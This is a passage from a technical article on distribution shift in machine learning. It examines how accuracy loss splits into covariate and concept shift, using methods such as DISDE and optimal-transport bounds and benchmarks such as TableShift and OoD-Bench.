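An alternative is to add up the points lost to concept shift in all pairs and divide by the total drop. In five of the six natural pairs that Liu and colleagues use as illustrations (83 percent), concept shift accounts for more than half of the drop. Across all six, it accounts for 56 of the 79 points lost, or 71 percent. These pairs are not a typical sample, but they show that concept shift's share of the total loss can differ from the proportion of pairs in which it accounts for most of the loss.

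### What a study should report

A study should name the model, the loss and the features used to compare cases, and give all three terms in points alongside the share. Where the data allow it, the study should also give the concept-shift term for source inputs and for target inputs. If the two lead to different conclusions, the study should say that the conclusion depends on the weighting.

Readers also need evidence that the domain classifier worked, such as a comparison of the weighted inputs, a calibration curve and the effective sample sizes. The confidence interval should be for the share itself, because the concept-shift term and the drop come from the same records and their errors are related. A bootstrap can provide this interval if it refits the domain classifier on every resample. A study of many pairs should report the number of pairs before and after any filtering and the full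 range of shares.

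## Inputs that occur in only one of the two distributions

An input that occurs in only one of the two distributions has a conditional risk only in that distribution. If everyone in the source is 25 or under, for example, there is no source risk for 60-year-olds. Inputs that occur in both distributions have both risks, although the share of the accuracy loss attributed to concept shift still depends on the choice of weights.

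### A relation with no cases

P(Y=1|X=x) is the fraction of cases with input x that have a positive label. If the source has no cases with input x, this fraction is 0/0, which is undefined. The formal definition of conditional probability, which also covers continuous inputs, only requires that averaging P(Y=1|X=x) over any group of source inputs gives the proportion of positive labels in that group. Inputs that never occur in the source do not affect these averages, so the definition allows P(Y=1|X=x) to take any value for them.

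Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use this to show that weighting concept shift by target inputs can give an arbitrary answer. Let Z be the inputs that occur only in the target, q(Z) their share of target cases, r the model's error rate on them in the target, and c the error rate it would have had on them in the source. They contribute

q(Z) · (r − c)

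to the concept-shift term. If Z makes up half of the target and r is 0.4, the contribution is 20 points when c is 0 and −30 points when c is 1. More records from the same two distributions would not narrow this range, because none of them bear on c.

Sometimes c has a true value that is missing from the data. For example, if a survey team sampled only near a college campus, older people still live in the area, and someone could interview them. In other cases it is unclear what c would mean. A children's hospital has no 60-year-old patients, so there is no relation between their records and outcomes there that could differ from another hospital's.

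### Where DISDE puts the loss

DISDE's shared distribution gives no weight to inputs that are missing from either the source or the target. DISDE therefore counts the loss on inputs that occur only in the target as part of the S→Q covariate term, whatever caused that loss.

Suppose the source contains only input a, while half of the target cases are a and half are b. The model's error rate on a is 0.10 in both places, and its error rate on b in the target is 0.50. The overall error rate rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Because S consists entirely of a, the concept-shift term is zero and the S→Q term is 0.20. Two different situations fit these data:

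| | Error on b if the source had such cases | Loss due to a changed relation | DISDE's concept-shift share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation in both places | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Different relation for b | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0% |

In the second situation, the changed relation is responsible for the entire loss, but DISDE attributes all of it to covariate shift.

This also limits what the census test with only young people in the source can show. DISDE correctly attributed almost all of the loss to the S→Q term, but it would have attributed the older people's loss to that term even if they had come from a state with a different job market. Cai and colleagues suggest collecting data on the new cases when the S→Q term is large, but whether this works depends on where the data come from. Labelled cases from the target help whether or not the job market differs, while older people from the source state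 would be a good substitute only if the relation between inputs and labels is the same in both places.

The convention makes the concept-shift share too low when a changed relation raises the error on new inputs, and too high when it lowers that error. A rise is probably more common, though less reliably so than on shared inputs. The model has fitted the source relation on shared inputs, so a change there usually raises the error. On new inputs it is extrapolating, so a change can more easily bring the labels closer to its predictions by chance. If poor overlap has distorted the counts of census pairs in this way, concept shift is probably somewhat more dominant than the counts suggest. An inaccurate domain classifier can have the opposite effect.

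### More features, less overlap

People who match on age and sex may differ in occupation, and those who match on all three may differ in place of birth. Each added feature gives the domain classifier another way to distinguish source from target.

Suppose every feature is binary, independent of the others, and equal to 1 in 60 percent of source cases and 40 percent of target cases. With one feature, the best possible domain classifier is right 60 percent of the time. With 20 features it is right 81 percent of the time, and with 100 features 98 percent. The two distributions still overlap, because every combination of values can occur in both, but with many features most cases are clearly more typical of one than the other.

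D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, analyse the same problem for the propensity score, the counterpart in causal studies of the domain classifier's probability π(x). They study strict overlap, which requires

η ≤ π(x) ≤ 1 − η

for some fixed η above zero. No domain classifier can then be right more than 1 − η of the time, however many features it uses. With equal numbers of source and target cases, the total information that the features carry about a record's origin, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most (1 − 2η) · log((1 − η)/η). This limit does not depend on the number of features. As features are added, the average amount of new information that each one provides about the origin must therefore shrink toward zero.

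Strict overlap can fail even with one feature. D'Amour and colleagues show that if the feature is normally distributed in both populations, strict overlap holds only when the two distributions are identical. The earlier linear example, with input means of 0 and 2, therefore violates strict overlap, which DISDE's confidence intervals rely on, even though its shared distribution exists.

Extra features do no harm if they add no information about where a record came from, which can happen when a few other features account for all the differences between the places. At least one feature in Ding and colleagues' income task, place of birth, is likely to cause trouble. Most people in Puerto Rico were born there, and few Californians were. If Liu and colleagues kept this feature among their nine inputs, the shared distribution for California and Puerto Rico would give little weight to typical residents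 of either place and much more to people born elsewhere.

Adding features also leaves fewer unrecorded variables that could change the relation between inputs and outcomes, and D'Amour and colleagues point out the same tension in causal studies. If the concept-shift share falls after a column is added, the column may have explained the difference in outcomes, or it may have made the two populations harder to compare. Among Liu and colleagues' comparisons between places, the accident data have the most inputs, 47, and the smallest proportion of pairs in which concept shift dominates. Either explanation could contribute to this, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to tell.

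### Comparing nearby inputs instead of identical ones

Chen and Xia avoid the missing relation by comparing source cases with similar target cases, even if no two have the same input. They choose the pairs with optimal transport, which matches all of the source distribution to all of the target distribution with the smallest total distance between paired inputs.

A matching γ gives the amount of source input x that goes to target input x′. Let d(x, x′) be the distance between the two. Chen and Xia define covariate shift as the lowest possible value of

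D_X = E_γ[d(x, x′)] + β · H(γ).

H(γ) is the relative entropy between the matching and one that pairs source and target cases at random. It is zero for random pairing and grows as the matching becomes more selective. The parameter β is usually small, so most pairs are still close together. Any β above zero guarantees a single best matching, γ*, and makes it faster to compute. With β = 0, D_X is the ordinary Wasserstein-1 distance.

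Their concept shift is the average distance between the label distributions of matched inputs:

D_Y|X = E_γ*[W₁(P(Y|x), Q(Y|x′))].

W₁ is again the Wasserstein-1 distance, now between label distributions. For a label of 0 or 1, it is the absolute difference between the two probabilities of a positive label. The formula uses P(Y|x) only where the source has cases and Q(Y|x′) only where the target has cases, so both are always defined. If the source and target have the same distribution of inputs and β is zero, each input is matched to itself, and the definition measures how much the labels differ at identical inputs.

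These two quantities give an upper limit on the target error:

target error ≤ source error + L_h · L′ · D_X + L · D_Y|X.

The three constants are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. The model's output changes by at most L_h per unit of distance between inputs. The loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the label and L′ per unit of change in the prediction. The proof compares each source case with its matched target case and adds up the largest change in loss that their different inputs and labels could cause.

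The bound covers regression and classification and allows labels to be partly random, but its Lipschitz conditions exclude some common models. XGBoost's predictions jump at the splits of its trees, so with continuous inputs it generally has no finite L_h, and the bound does not cover its accuracy drops. A classifier that outputs only "yes" or "no" has the same problem. The bound suits models with smooth outputs, such as many neural networks, when the loss is also smooth.

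### Estimating the two shifts

Chen and Xia's algorithm, DataShifts, takes labelled records from both distributions and matches them as closely as possible. Using the average distance between matched records as the measure of covariate shift would overestimate it, because two samples from the same distribution rarely contain identical records. This error shrinks only at about the rate N^(−1/d), where N is the number of records and d the number of features. With 20 features, halving the error would take about a million times as much data.

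DataShifts therefore splits each sample in half. It measures the distances between source and target halves, then subtracts the distances between halves of the same sample, which are due to chance:

D̂_X² = ½W(P₁, Q₁)² + ½W(P₂, Q₂)² − ½W(P₁, P₂)² − ½W(Q₁, Q₂)².

P₁ and P₂ are the halves of the source sample, Q₁ and Q₂ are the halves of the target sample, and W is the matching cost. The estimate is the square root of the absolute value of the right-hand side, which can be negative by chance.

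DataShifts estimates concept shift by averaging the distance between the actual labels of matched records. This estimate is too high when labels are partly random. If 70 percent of graduates earn more than $50,000 in both places, two graduates picked at random have different labels 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The estimate for graduates would be 0.42, although the true concept shift is zero.

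Chen and Xia proved a limit on this bias that depends on how unpredictable the labels are, and tested it on artificial data with a true concept shift of 1.0. The bias was 0.14 when the label noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, 0.49 when it was 1, and 1.45 when it was 2. Labels in the census tasks are hard to predict, so the bias there could be large.

### Enzymes, coloured digits and drawings

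The enzyme data come from a contest that the biotechnology company Novozymes ran on Kaggle, a data-science competition site. Contestants predicted the temperature at which mutated enzymes lose their structure. The data contain 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families. Chen and Xia used 60 families as the source and each of the other 120 as a separate target. They trained a small neural network on 20 features and measured its absolute error.

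For most targets, the estimated bound was slightly above the actual error. The concept-shift term was large, and Chen and Xia conclude that concept shift made the contest so hard. The evidence for this is weaker than the close fit suggests. With absolute error, the concept-shift estimate is the average error from predicting each target label using the labels of its matched source records. This would be expected to track the error of a neural network trained on the same source even if the relation between inputs and labels had not changed. Chen and Xia also used the 60 families with the smallest error in a preliminary model as the source, so the targets were harder from the start. Families had an average of 50 records, so many of the individual estimates are probably imprecise.

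The other two tests use images and match them by a neural network's internal features. ColoredMNIST has 70,000 images of handwritten digits in two classes, and the relationship between colour and class differs across domains. PACS has 9,991 images of objects in different visual styles. Chen and Xia compared ordinary training with CORAL and MMD, two methods that make features from different domains more alike, and computed the bound at regular intervals during training.

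| Dataset | Features used for matching | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Novozymes | 20 input columns | Bound close to the error on 120 targets |
| ColoredMNIST | 128 network features | Bound follows the error; both tend to be lower with CORAL and MMD |
| PACS | 2,048 network features | Bound much looser, but it follows the error within each run |

In one ColoredMNIST domain, the estimated concept shift, apparently on a scale from 0 to 2, stayed between 1.45 and 1.49 as β rose from 0.001 to 0.2. The choice of β therefore matters little, at least in this example. A large concept shift also makes sense, because the relationship between colour and class is reversed in that domain.

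### An unchanged rule that counts as concept shift

Suppose every source case has x = 0, every target case has x = 1, and y = x in both distributions. Any matching must pair x = 0 with x = 1, so the covariate shift is 1. The matched labels are also 0 and 1, so the concept shift is 1 too, even though the labelling rule is the same in both distributions.

The data would look identical if the rule were "always 0" in the source and "always 1" in the target. The rule really would have changed then, and the measured concept shift would again be 1. DISDE gives no result in either case because the places have no inputs in common.

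The bound holds in this example but can be very loose. A model that always predicts 0 has no error in the source and an absolute error of 1 in the target, which equals its bound because L_h = 0. A model that has learned y = x has no error in either distribution, but its bound is 2.

The problem also arises when the two places share every input, as in the invented college example from the start. The table gives the true values for that example's two targets, with β = 0 and a distance of 1 between having a degree and not having one.

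| | Does the relation change? | DISDE's concept-shift term for rule A | Chen and Xia's concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates rise from 50% to 80% | No | 0 | 0.18 |
| Graduates above $50,000 fall from 70% to 40% | Yes | 0.15 | 0.15 |

For 30 percent of the cases in the first row, the matching has to pair a person without a degree in the source with a graduate in the target. Their chances of a high income differ by 60 percentage points, so the concept-shift value is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The pure covariate shift therefore gets a higher value than the pure concept shift.

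An earlier version of the paper, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025), distinguishes "point" shift from "pair" shift. Point shift compares labels at the same input, so it requires both distributions to cover the same inputs, while pair shift compares matched inputs. Only pair shift can always be estimated, but it mixes changes in the labeling rule with differences between the inputs.

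Suppose the probability of a positive label changes by at most K per unit of distance between inputs. A labeling rule that is the same in both distributions can then produce a measured concept shift of at most K times the average distance between matched inputs, so a larger value would mean that the rule had changed. This bound assumes that K holds between source and target inputs, including in regions where one distribution has no inputs, and the data cannot fully test this assumption.

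Chen and Xia's results also cannot be compared with DISDE's shares. DISDE's terms add up to one model's change in loss, while Chen and Xia's add up to an upper bound, so concept shift's fraction of the bound is not its fraction of the loss. Their concept shift can also never be negative. If the proportion of graduates above $50,000 rose from 70 to 95 percent, rule A would become more accurate, but the measured concept shift would be 0.125. Their covariate shift is measured in units of input distance, so recording age in months instead of years can change both the matching and the result, but it would not change DISDE's terms. A large concept-shift term for the 120 enzyme families is therefore not comparable to a concept-shift share above one half for 120 pairs of states.

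## Label shift, and results from other benchmarks and kinds of data

By the census counts, concept shift accounts for most of the lost accuracy. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) seems to conflict with this. Across 15 tabular tasks, models lost more accuracy where the proportion of positive labels changed more, and the loss had no clear relation to the paper's measure of concept shift.

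### How TableShift measured the shifts

The tasks come from health care, lending, education, voting and public benefits. Each task's source and target data differ by design in one variable, such as region or type of health insurance. Where several splits were plausible, Gardner and colleagues chose one that caused a large accuracy drop. They compared 19 training methods and tuned each using only source data. The table gives XGBoost's results on six of the tasks, with source figures before the arrows and target figures after them.

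| What the model predicts | Source and target differ in | Positive labels | XGBoost's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High level of lead in a child's blood | Poverty | 2.9% → 8.0% | 97.1% → 92.0% |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of hospital stay | 1.2% → 7.5% | 98.8% → 92.5% |
| Seriously late payment on a home equity loan (HELOC) | An outside company's risk score | 25.5% → 56.9% | 74.5% → 43.1% |
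| Public health insurance | Disability | 22.4% → 63.6% | 80.5% → 66.1% |
| Correct answer in an online tutoring program (ASSISTments) | School | 69.5% → 43.7% | 93.0% → 59.1% |
| Income above $56,000 | Region | 32.1% → 39.8% | 82.1% → 79.2% |

Their measure of label shift is the squared change in the proportion of positive labels:

Δ_y = [Q(Y=1) − P(Y=1)]².

Its correlation with the accuracy drop was about 0.7. The four tasks with the largest label shift also had the four largest drops.

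Part of this relation is arithmetic. In the first three rows, XGBoost is exactly as accurate as a rule that predicts "no" for everyone. Such a rule loses one point of accuracy for each percentage-point rise in the share of positive labels. In the childhood-lead task, all 12 methods tested had the same in-distribution accuracy and the same out-of-distribution accuracy, so the 5.1-point drop simply reflects a 5.1-point rise in the share of children with high lead levels.

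The change in label rates also does not show which shift caused it. In the invented college example, 40 percent of people in the source earn more than $50,000. Covariate shift alone raises this to 58 percent, because there are more graduates, and concept shift alone lowers it to 25 percent, because fewer graduates earn that much. Gardner and colleagues call any change in P(Y) label shift, which they acknowledge is a loose use of the term.

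The two findings can therefore both be true, even of the same pair. The proportion of high earners is 41 percent in California and 11 percent in Puerto Rico, which gives a Δ_y of 0.09. That would be the third-largest label shift in TableShift, yet DISDE attributes 89 percent of the accuracy drop to concept shift.

Gardner and colleagues also report that source accuracy and Δ_y together explain 99 percent of the variation in target accuracy, which overstates the fit. An ordinary regression on XGBoost's published accuracies for the 15 tasks explains about 77 percent. The figure rises to 99 percent if one drops the intercept and measures variation from zero instead of from the average accuracy, which is probably what they did.

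Their measure of concept shift has a more serious problem. They trained a neural network on the source, ran it on inputs from both places, and compared the means and covariances of its internal activations. These activations depend only on the inputs, so reversing every label in the target would not change the measure. It is a second measure of covariate shift, and its weak relation to the accuracy drop is therefore not evidence against concept shift.

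They measured covariate shift with an optimal-transport distance between datasets. This distance was not clearly related to the accuracy drop either, but its correlation with the concept-shift measure was 0.99, so they tentatively suggested that covariate shift might explain most of the loss that label rates do not. The correlation depends on two intensive-care tasks with thousands of columns, whose values on both measures are in the tens of billions. Without them, it would be about −0.1.

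Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, proposes a measure that does use the labels. Two classifiers try to tell which place a record came from. One sees only the input, and the other also sees the label. The measure is the improvement that the label brings:

D = CE(Z|X) − CE(Z|X, Y).

Z is the place, and CE is each classifier's cross-entropy, which is its average error in predicting Z on records it was not trained on. Under pure covariate shift, the label adds no information about the place once the input is known, so D is zero. For the concept shift in the college example, D is 0.033 bits, on a scale where 1 bit would identify the place completely. D measures the size of the change rather than its effect on a model, but using it would have been a fairer test of whether concept shift is associated with larger drops in accuracy.

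### When label shift counts as concept shift

Label shift in the strict sense means that the inputs within each label keep their distribution, so Q(x|y) = P(x|y). Bayes' rule then gives

Q(y|x) ∝ P(y|x) · q(y)/p(y),

where p(y) and q(y) are the frequencies of label y in the source and the target. The relation between inputs and labels therefore changes for every input that leaves some doubt about the label.

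Suppose positive labels rise from 50 to 80 percent. The factor q(y)/p(y) is 1.6 for positive labels and 0.4 for negative ones. A case with a 0.3 chance of a positive label in the source has a chance of

0.3 × 1.6 / (0.3 × 1.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.63

in the target, so the best prediction changes from "negative" to "positive".

The next example has two inputs, a and b, and the same rise in positive labels. The model predicts "negative" for a and "positive" for b, which is the best rule in the source.

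| | Input a | Input b |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the source | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Frequency in the target | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Positive labels in the source | 30% | 90% |
| Positive labels in the target | 63% | 97% |

Accuracy falls from 76.7 to 66.7 percent. DISDE attributes a loss of 16.6 points to concept shift and a gain of 6.6 points to covariate shift, so concept shift's share of the 10-point net loss is 166 percent.

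This loss is unusually easy to repair. The modeller can retrain on the source data, giving positive cases a weight of 1.6 and negative cases a weight of 0.4. The new model predicts "positive" for both inputs and is right 80 percent of the time in the target, which is the best possible accuracy with these inputs. To set the weights, the modeller needs only the target's label frequencies, which can be worked out from unlabelled target records. Input a makes up 40 percent of positive cases and 93.3 percent of negative ones, so if 50.7 percent of target records have input a, 80 percent of them all must be positive. A large concept-shift share therefore doesn't always mean the modeller needs new columns or labels.

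How much of the concept shift in real data is of this simple kind? Published accuracies allow a rough check. Let A₁ be a model's accuracy on positive cases and A₀ its accuracy on negative cases. Under pure label shift neither changes, so

accuracy drop = [q(1) − p(1)] · (A₀ − A₁).

If label shift is the only change, accuracy can't drop by more than the change in the proportion of positive labels. In TableShift's ASSISTments task, that proportion changed by 25.8 percentage points, but all 11 models tested lost at least 33.9 points of accuracy, so label shift alone cannot explain the loss. In most of the other TableShift tasks, the drop is within the limit, which is consistent with pure label shift but does not establish it.

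By the same formula, pure label shift is very unlikely for California and Puerto Rico. To lose about ten points of accuracy when the share of high earners falls by 30 points, the model would have to classify correctly practically every high earner in California but only about 68 percent of everyone else. A model trained for overall accuracy should not be so much more accurate on high earners, especially as most of the Californians are not high earners. Reweighting the classes would probably not have been enough to recover the lost accuracy.

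TableShift tested two methods meant to protect against label shift. Neither eliminated the accuracy drops, and they often lowered accuracy in both the source and the target. On the public health insurance task, one of them had 77.6 percent accuracy in the source and 36.4 percent in the target, exactly the accuracy of predicting "no" for everyone. These methods were not given the target's label frequencies and had to allow for a range of possible ones, so their failure does not show that reweighting to known frequencies fails.

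Real data rarely meet the strict definition of label shift. *RLSbench* covers "relaxed" label shift, in which label frequencies change and the inputs within each label also change a little. It has more than 500 source–target pairs from 14 datasets, including images and tables. Many popular methods for adapting neural networks do badly when label frequencies change, but the benchmark also reports simple fixes that help.

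### Shifts named after the variable that differs

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tests nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift datasets. These models are trained on many tables in advance. Given labelled records from a new table, they predict the remaining labels without further training.

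Loza and colleagues measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. ROC-AUC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060 from source to target. The largest losses were on childhood lead and the smallest on voting, where the target is the southern United States. They write that every model got worse, but they also report a few negative gaps, meaning slight improvements.

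They call the shift in the voting data geographic, the one in the lead data socioeconomic, and the one in the HELOC data label shift. These names don't establish how the distributions differ. Poverty, for example, could change the mix of children, the risk for children with the same questionnaire answers, or both. The proportion of positive labels nearly tripled in the lead data, so "label shift" would fit that dataset too.

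The change in ROC-AUC on HELOC rules out pure label shift. ROC-AUC compares the scores of positive and negative cases, and pure label shift changes neither group's score distribution, so ROC-AUC would have stayed the same apart from sampling error. Something besides the label proportions must have changed, which is unsurprising because Gardner and colleagues split these data by a risk score.

The score is also one of the dataset's columns. If the modeller keeps it as an input, the source and target have no inputs in common, and DISDE gives no result. If the modeller removes it, the model lacks a variable that differs between the two groups and helps predict late payment, which is likely to create concept shift. The same applies to other TableShift splits, such as those by disability or body weight.

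*Beyond IID* (2026), a larger comparison, sorts 142 tabular datasets by how their test records relate to their training records. The test records can be a random sample, come from a later time, or belong to new groups such as other hospitals. Tabular foundation models did well on random samples and remained competitive on later records, but older methods beat them on new groups. A new hospital can differ in its patients, its practices or both, so this result doesn't separate covariate shift from concept shift either.

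### Regret across demographic groups

Several TableShift tasks compare demographic groups, as older benchmarks did. The relative regret that Liu and colleagues calculated for five such comparisons is

E_Q[ℓ(f_P(X), Y)] / min_f E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] − 1.

Here f_P is the best model for the source, and the denominator is the lowest error that any model of the same type can reach in the target. In the college example, rule A's regret is zero under the covariate shift. Under the concept shift it is 40 percent, because rule A's error is 35 percent and the best rule's is 25 percent. In the label-shift example above, the regret is 67 percent.

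The five comparisons used Adult (older census records), COMPAS (data on criminal defendants), BRFSS (a telephone survey about health), and the income and public-coverage tasks from the newer census data. All five values are small, and Liu and colleagues show them only as bars in a chart.

Accuracy can drop a lot even when regret is small, because regret covers only the loss that a better model for the target could recover. TableShift's diabetes task also uses BRFSS, with non-Hispanic white people as the source and everyone else as the target. The best tree-based model lost 4.5 points of accuracy, while the proportion of people with diabetes was 4.7 points higher in the target. Most of this loss may be unavoidable, because predicting "no" becomes less accurate as the disease becomes more common.

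Relative regret also depends on how hard the task is. If a model's error is 2 percent and the best possible error is 1 percent, relative regret is 100 percent. If the errors are 31 and 30 percent, relative regret is about 3 percent, although the model could gain one point of accuracy in both cases. Income and health are hard to predict, so a small relative regret can still mean a noticeable number of avoidable wrong predictions.

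### Images and text

Liu and colleagues conjecture that images have less concept shift than tables, though they measured only tables. The conjecture extends to text, where labellers also usually see the same input as the model. It fails if labellers make many mistakes or follow different rules.

The argument is plausible for photographs of cats and dogs, but it does not cover all images and text. The label for a medical scan may come from a biopsy, which contains information the scan does not. A customer who gives a product three stars knows more about it than they put in the written review. People in different places may disagree about which comments are offensive.

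If the input nearly determines the label, label shift should matter less too. The same rise in positive labels from 50 to 80 percent increases a 0.01 chance of a positive label only to 0.04. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) reports an experiment that changed the training data in controlled ways and tested models on unchanged data. Altering the class proportions lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average. Adding noise to the inputs lowered it by about 2 points at a moderate level and caused severe failures at a higher one. These shifts are artificial, so the results show how much each kind can affect accuracy but not how common it is.

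Shifts in real images are hard to measure. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) points out that an exact measure of covariate shift would need the joint distribution of every pixel in every colour channel. The study avoided this problem by grouping cats and dogs as animals, and cars and trucks as vehicles, and then changing the ratio of cats to dogs or cars to trucks. The correct importance weights are known for this constructed shift, but it gives no information about natural shifts.

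Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench*, measured two kinds of shift in existing image datasets. They assume that a fixed rule assigns each image its label, using only some of its features. An airplane is an airplane whatever its colour and whether or not it is flying. Let z stand for the other features, such as colour or background. Ye and colleagues divide these into a set S, which occurs in only one of the two distributions, and a set T, which occurs in both. (This S is unrelated to DISDE's shared distribution.) The two shifts are

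diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

Diversity shift and correlation shift both range from 0 to 1. Diversity shift is large when the target has features that the source lacks, such as a new drawing style. Correlation shift is large when a feature occurs in both but goes with different labels in the target than in the source.

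For example, suppose half the photographs in both source and target show grass and half show a room. In the source, dogs appear in 90 percent of the grass photographs and 10 percent of the room photographs. In the target, they appear in 10 percent of the grass photographs and 90 percent of the room photographs. The diversity shift is 0 and the correlation shift is 0.8.

To estimate the two shifts, Ye and colleagues trained a neural network to tell source from target using both images and labels. They then estimated how its internal features were distributed in each. Diversity shift dominated in four datasets:

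- PACS and OfficeHome, which contain objects in different visual styles
- Terra Incognita, which contains photographs of wild animals from different locations
- Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from different hospitals

Correlation shift dominated in Colored MNIST, NICO (animals and vehicles in different contexts), and a modified version of CelebA (celebrity faces). Ye and colleagues also found a "non-trivial" correlation shift between ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and ImageNet-V2, a later test set that looks almost the same to people.

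Correlation shift can occur without concept shift in the whole image. In the dog example, the relation between the background and the label changes, but P(Y|X) does not, because anyone who sees the full photograph can still tell a dog from a cat. A model that relies on the background will lose accuracy, and DISDE would count that loss as concept shift if it compared images by background alone.

The *OoD-Bench* results neither confirm nor refute the conjecture, because Ye and colleagues assumed a fixed labelling rule and their method could not detect a change in it. Their results do show that unstable relations can occur even in images with reliable labels. The DISDE results for satellite images are closer to the census studies, but they cover only one pair, and the share depended on how the network had learned its features. There appears to be no count across many natural image or text pairs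 comparable to the census counts, so it is still unknown which shift usually dominates in such data.

### Medical data

*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives two reasons to expect concept shift in medical records, which are often tabular: hospitals differ in their standards of care, and patients differ in ways the data don't record, such as genetic changes in a tumour. The selection of patients also differs between hospitals and countries, which adds covariate shift.

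The way staff collect the data can also change. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, studied intensive-care patients whose doctors could order 21 laboratory tests. Doctors choose tests partly based on how ill a patient seems, so the timing of tests and the absence of a result can both indicate how ill the patient is. Testing patterns differ between patients admitted on weekdays and at weekends.

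Modellers often discard such information because they expect it to be unstable. Jeanselme and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict survival, the time until the next test and which results would be missing. Their model predicted deaths better than the alternatives, and its performance fell less when they moved it from weekday to weekend patients. Nastl and Hardt found a similar result for models with many columns. Jeanselme and colleagues did not divide the performance loss between covariate shift and concept shift.

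A hospital-readmission example in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* comes closer to a decomposition, and both kinds of shift mattered in it. One feature had the same column name at both hospitals but had been extracted differently, a problem that better data processing could fix without any new patients. But the method doesn't estimate concept shift's share of the loss, so this case can't be added to the census counts.

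### Repeated experiments at many sites

Social scientists face a similar problem when an experiment gives different results in different places. The participants may differ in recorded characteristics such as age, or people with the same recorded characteristics may respond differently. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) call the second difference conditional shift, which corresponds to concept shift. They analysed 680 studies at 65 sites from two large projects in which many research teams repeated the same experiments.

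Adjusting for the recorded characteristics usually did not explain the differences between sites, so conditional shift was too large to ignore. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work programs in which such characteristics explained less than 10 percent of the differences. This evidence agrees with the census results and comes from other populations and methods.

They also found, more surprisingly, that covariate shift can help predict the size of conditional shift. On a standardized scale, conditional shift was usually no larger than covariate shift. This is useful because researchers can measure covariate shift before they have outcomes from the new site.

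A model of random shifts offers an explanation. In its simplest form, moving to a new site changes every average by a random amount, and the typical size of the change is proportional to how much the quantity varies between people. Suppose the recorded characteristics explain a fraction R² of the variance in outcomes. The typical ratio of conditional shift to covariate shift, in the original units, is then

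√((1 − R²)/R²).

Conditional shift is typically three times as large as covariate shift if the characteristics explain 10 percent of the variance, and a third as large if they explain 90 percent. The standardized shifts are the same size in both cases.

If real shifts were like this, concept shift would tend to dominate where the inputs predict the outcome poorly, as in much survey data, and would be small where they nearly determine it, as in many labelled photographs. This fits both the census counts and the conjecture about images. But the replication results concern average effects in experiments, where a shift in either direction counts. A classifier's accuracy changes only if its predictions become wrong more or less often, so the same ratio may not hold for accuracy drops. Real shifts also may not be random. For example, a state that changes its insurance rules can alter the relation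 between income and coverage without changing who lives there.

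## What the finding means for comparing and repairing models

A modeller preparing for a new place often has labelled records only from the old one, so they pick the model that is most accurate there. This works if models that are more accurate in the old place are also more accurate in the new one. The census and traffic results suggest that concept shift makes this less reliable, and that common robust training methods do little to help.

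### Whether the better model stays better

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that choosing models by source accuracy works very well for many image datasets. They trained many kinds of models, from nearest neighbours to large neural networks, on the same source and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. On a scale that stretches out accuracies near 0 and 100 percent, the points lay close to a straight line. Models could lose a lot of accuracy on the target, but their ranking barely changed.

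R² measures how closely points follow such a line. It is the fraction of the variation in target accuracy that source accuracy explains. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested on a newly collected version of it, R² was 0.997. For 162 satellite-image models, it was 0.984.

Liu and colleagues drew similar charts for their seven illustrative pairs, with one point for every configuration of 22 training methods.

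| Source → target | Concept-shift share | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Income in California, younger → older (constructed) | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public coverage in New York, 2010 → 2017 | 13% | 0.75 |
| US Accident, California → Oregon | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public coverage, Nebraska → Louisiana | 62% | 0.38 |
| Mobility, Mississippi → Hawaii | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi, New York City → Bogotá | 100% | 0.51 |

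The two pairs with mostly covariate shift have the highest R², but R² otherwise tracks the type of shift only loosely. Among the five pairs where concept shift dominates, the taxi pair has both the largest concept-shift share and the highest R². The accident pair has the smallest share, and its source accuracy predicts almost nothing about its target accuracy. Across these five pairs, the correlation between share and R² is positive, at about 0.6, though five points are too few to conclude much from it.

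The invented college example shows why the relation is loose. The table adds a rule C, which predicts "above" for everyone.

| | Source | Target, covariate shift | Target, concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A: "above" for graduates only | 80% | 74% | 65% |
| Rule B: "below" for everyone | 60% | 42% | 75% |
| Rule C: "above" for everyone | 40% | 58% | 25% |

Under covariate shift, rule A stays first because it makes the best prediction for both kinds of people. B and C change places because each is right about a different group and the sizes of the groups have changed. Under concept shift, even the best rule can lose first place, as A does to B, but the ranking stays the same if the share of graduates earning above $50,000 falls only to 60 percent.

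Part of the scatter in Liu and colleagues' charts may come from models that nobody would use. A model that predicts "below" for everyone is right about 59 percent of the time in California and 89 percent in Puerto Rico, while the tuned XGBoost model scores about 81 and 72 percent. The charts include every configuration, so a few that learned almost nothing could pull the fitted line far from the useful models. Removing them would not necessarily raise R², because source accuracy can explain little of the variation in target accuracy when it is nearly equal across models.

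### The linear trend in TableShift

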